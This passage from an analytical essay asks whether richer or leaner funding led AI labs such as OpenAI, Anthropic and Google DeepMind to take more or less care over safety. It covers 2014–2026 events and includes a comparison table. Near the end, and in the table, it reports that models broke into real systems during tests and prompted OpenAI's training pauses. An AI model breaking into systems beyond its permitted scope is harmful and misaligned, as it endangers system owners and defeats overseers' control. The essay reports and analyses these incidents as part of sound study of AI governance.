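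An agreement on pace also faced legal and political obstacles. Competitors who agree to produce less can break antitrust law. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reported that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said safety mattered too much to wait for an exemption, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been working together for several weeks. A bill before Congress would exempt sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, which is much narrower than an agreement on pace. Kitson thought a new law was unlikely before the end of the year, and President Trump dismissed the warnings of existential danger as fabrications.

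Progress since then has been modest. Outsiders have been able to examine both labs, with METR and Redwood reporting findings at OpenAI and METR assessing Anthropic. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, sets out guidelines for the safety documents that a lab should have to produce before it continues a frontier training run. The company calls full safety cases, like those in aviation, an aspiration.

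The three labs also want to set up a joint standards body without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Musk's company is not among the three. A standards body could help labs trust that their rivals are following the same rules, but one run by the labs would have little power over a member that left. The companies have not yet put any common limit on speed into effect.

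### The November statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, a group of public figures called it "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The nonprofit Center for AI Safety led the campaign, and the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

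The signatories agree on little else. They include Oliver Hart, one of the economists behind the idea of amoral drift, and Rumman Chowdhury, who led the Twitter team that Musk cut in 2022. But *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they also include Guillaume Verdon, a leader of a movement that wants AI to advance faster. Some, such as the Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, run AI companies. The breadth of the list makes it hard to dismiss as one faction's complaint, though it also means that people signed for different reasons.

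The charge of racing is stronger, since Anthropic's plan depends on staying at the frontier. The word "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced and defended in public. It is a fairer description of the years before, when Anthropic let people believe its promise to pause was binding despite the escape clause, as Williams and Freund note.

At the listing the next day, Amodei said that how AI turned out would depend on how much attention people paid to safety, and that an "obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). His remarks did not address the charge about weaker pledges. Anthropic's fullest answer to that charge is still the one it gave in February, that it could not keep those promises alone.

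Anthropic also faces political pressure for being too cautious. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its safety views could bring "disproportionate regulatory action". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the company has been losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Because the government was punishing Anthropic for caution while former allies were accusing it of recklessness, it is hard to know how much of its conduct in 2026 was due to money.

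### Google DeepMind's steadier money

Google DeepMind is the closest thing to a control group because it has had a rich owner since Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and did not have to sell a product to survive. The lab lost £477 million in 2019, the year OpenAI had to find investors, and its parent wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt.

For years, this seems to have allowed Google and DeepMind to be patient. DeepMind published research on AI safety and released few products, and Google kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, away from the general public, partly out of concern for its reputation. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group and had the combined lab build Gemini. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the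 company of breaking an international commitment, while Google described the March release as experimental.

DeepMind's safety work also grew. Members of its team for the dangers of advanced AI say the team expanded by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. The lab published its policy on catastrophic risks that May. But Semafor reports that DeepMind's chief executive, like Amodei, has suggested that no single company can slow down without regulation.

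Competition is a better explanation than a change in the supply of capital for why DeepMind began to hurry after ChatGPT, because its owner, Alphabet, was rich both before and after. The comparison isn't perfect, because Alphabet also spent far more on AI after 2022, and the merger changed who made the decisions.

### Testing the two hypotheses

| Period and company | Funding | Safety decisions | Rival explanations |
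|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019, OpenAI | Donations far below pledges | Released GPT-2 in stages; took investors | No close rival and no product to delay |
| 2022–2023, Anthropic | FTX's $500 million, then its bankruptcy | Held back Claude, then released it | ChatGPT |
| 2022–2023, Twitter | Heavy debt | Cut its ethics team | New owner's views |
| 2022–2023, Microsoft and Meta | Downturn, but still profitable | Cut or dispersed teams | Rush to release generative AI |
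| 2023–2025, OpenAI | Multibillion-dollar rounds | Closed safety teams; shortened tests | Competition, internal conflict, automated tests |
| 2023–2025, Anthropic | Rapidly growing investment | Added ASL-3 protections | Its own policy; more capable models |
| February 2026, Anthropic | Record funding | Dropped its promise to pause | Competition, politics, unclear tests |
| August–October 2026, OpenAI | Much cash, growing losses | Paused training twice | Break-ins and Astra's hacking ability |
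| 2014–2026, Google DeepMind | Steady support from its parent | Larger safety team; faster releases | ChatGPT |

The hypothesis that richer labs take more care fits Twitter's cuts, Anthropic's new protections and the growth of DeepMind's safety team. It doesn't fit Microsoft and Meta, which cut teams they could easily afford, or OpenAI, which tested GPT-4 for months but tested o3 for days when it was much richer.

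The rival hypothesis predicts shorter testing, and Anthropic's February decision also fits it. But if easy money simply removed restraint, OpenAI should not have stopped training within months of raising $122 billion. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why a lack of money in 2019 pushed OpenAI towards investors and products, which made it a faster competitor.

The cases make more sense if one separates safety measures that cost money from those that take time. Classifiers, monitoring and larger safety teams cost money, and labs generally added them as they grew richer. Long tests and pauses make a lab lose ground to rivals, and labs became less willing to accept this as competition increased, regardless of how much money they had. OpenAI's pauses are the exception, and they followed incidents that made continuing look dangerous to OpenAI itself. However, this interpretation was fitted to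 nine rows of a table, so it needs testing on future events.

Rising capability makes every comparison over time harder. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are stricter than anything it had in 2022, but its models have also become far more dangerous, and nobody knows whether the protections or the danger has grown faster. In the summer of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into real systems during tests, so having more money than a rival did not prevent such incidents. Incidents are also hard to compare across years, because GPT-2 could not have done this in 2019 however careless OpenAI was.

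Politics could make funding appear to have the opposite of its real effect, and this may have happened in February 2026. Suppose a lab raises $30 billion in the same month that the government turns against safety rules, and then weakens its safety policy. If the money made the lab slightly more careful but the politics made it much less careful, the lab would still become less careful overall, and the money could look like the cause.

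Publicity distorts the record too. Few journalists followed OpenAI closely in 2018, but by 2025 they had many current and former employees to call. Labs also publish more of their own safety decisions than they used to. There is therefore more evidence of both carelessness and care from the flush years, and lean years may look uneventful only because fewer people were watching.

A fairer test would need labs whose funding changed for reasons unrelated to AI, as happened to hospitals when their banks faced new stress tests. FTX's bankruptcy comes closest, since it had nothing to do with Anthropic's research, but ChatGPT was released less than three weeks later, which makes the effects of the two events hard to separate.
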